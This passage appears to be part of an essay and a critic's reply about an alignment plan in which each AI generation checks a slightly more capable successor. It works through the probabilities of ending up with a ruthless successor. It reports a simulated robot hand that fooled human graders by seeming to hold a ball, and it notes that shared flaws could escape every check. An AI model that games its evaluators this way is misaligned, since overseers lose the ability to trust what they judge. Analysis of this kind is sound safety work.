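The plan depends on each generation being more reliable than the last. If every handover has a 1% chance of producing a ruthless successor, the chance of getting at least one in 50 handovers is about 40%. If the risk starts at 1% and halves with each handover, the total chance stays below 2%, however many handovers there are.

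A critic replies that the essay assumes the problem is already solved, because developers can reward only behavior that looks right to them. In one early experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to fool human graders by appearing to hold a ball that it wasn't holding. The essay's author answers that nobody would need to judge a system vastly smarter than themselves, because each generation of AI systems would check only a slightly more capable one. That would help with mistakes the older system can recognize, but a flaw it shares with its successor could pass every check and be copied thousands of times in each generation.
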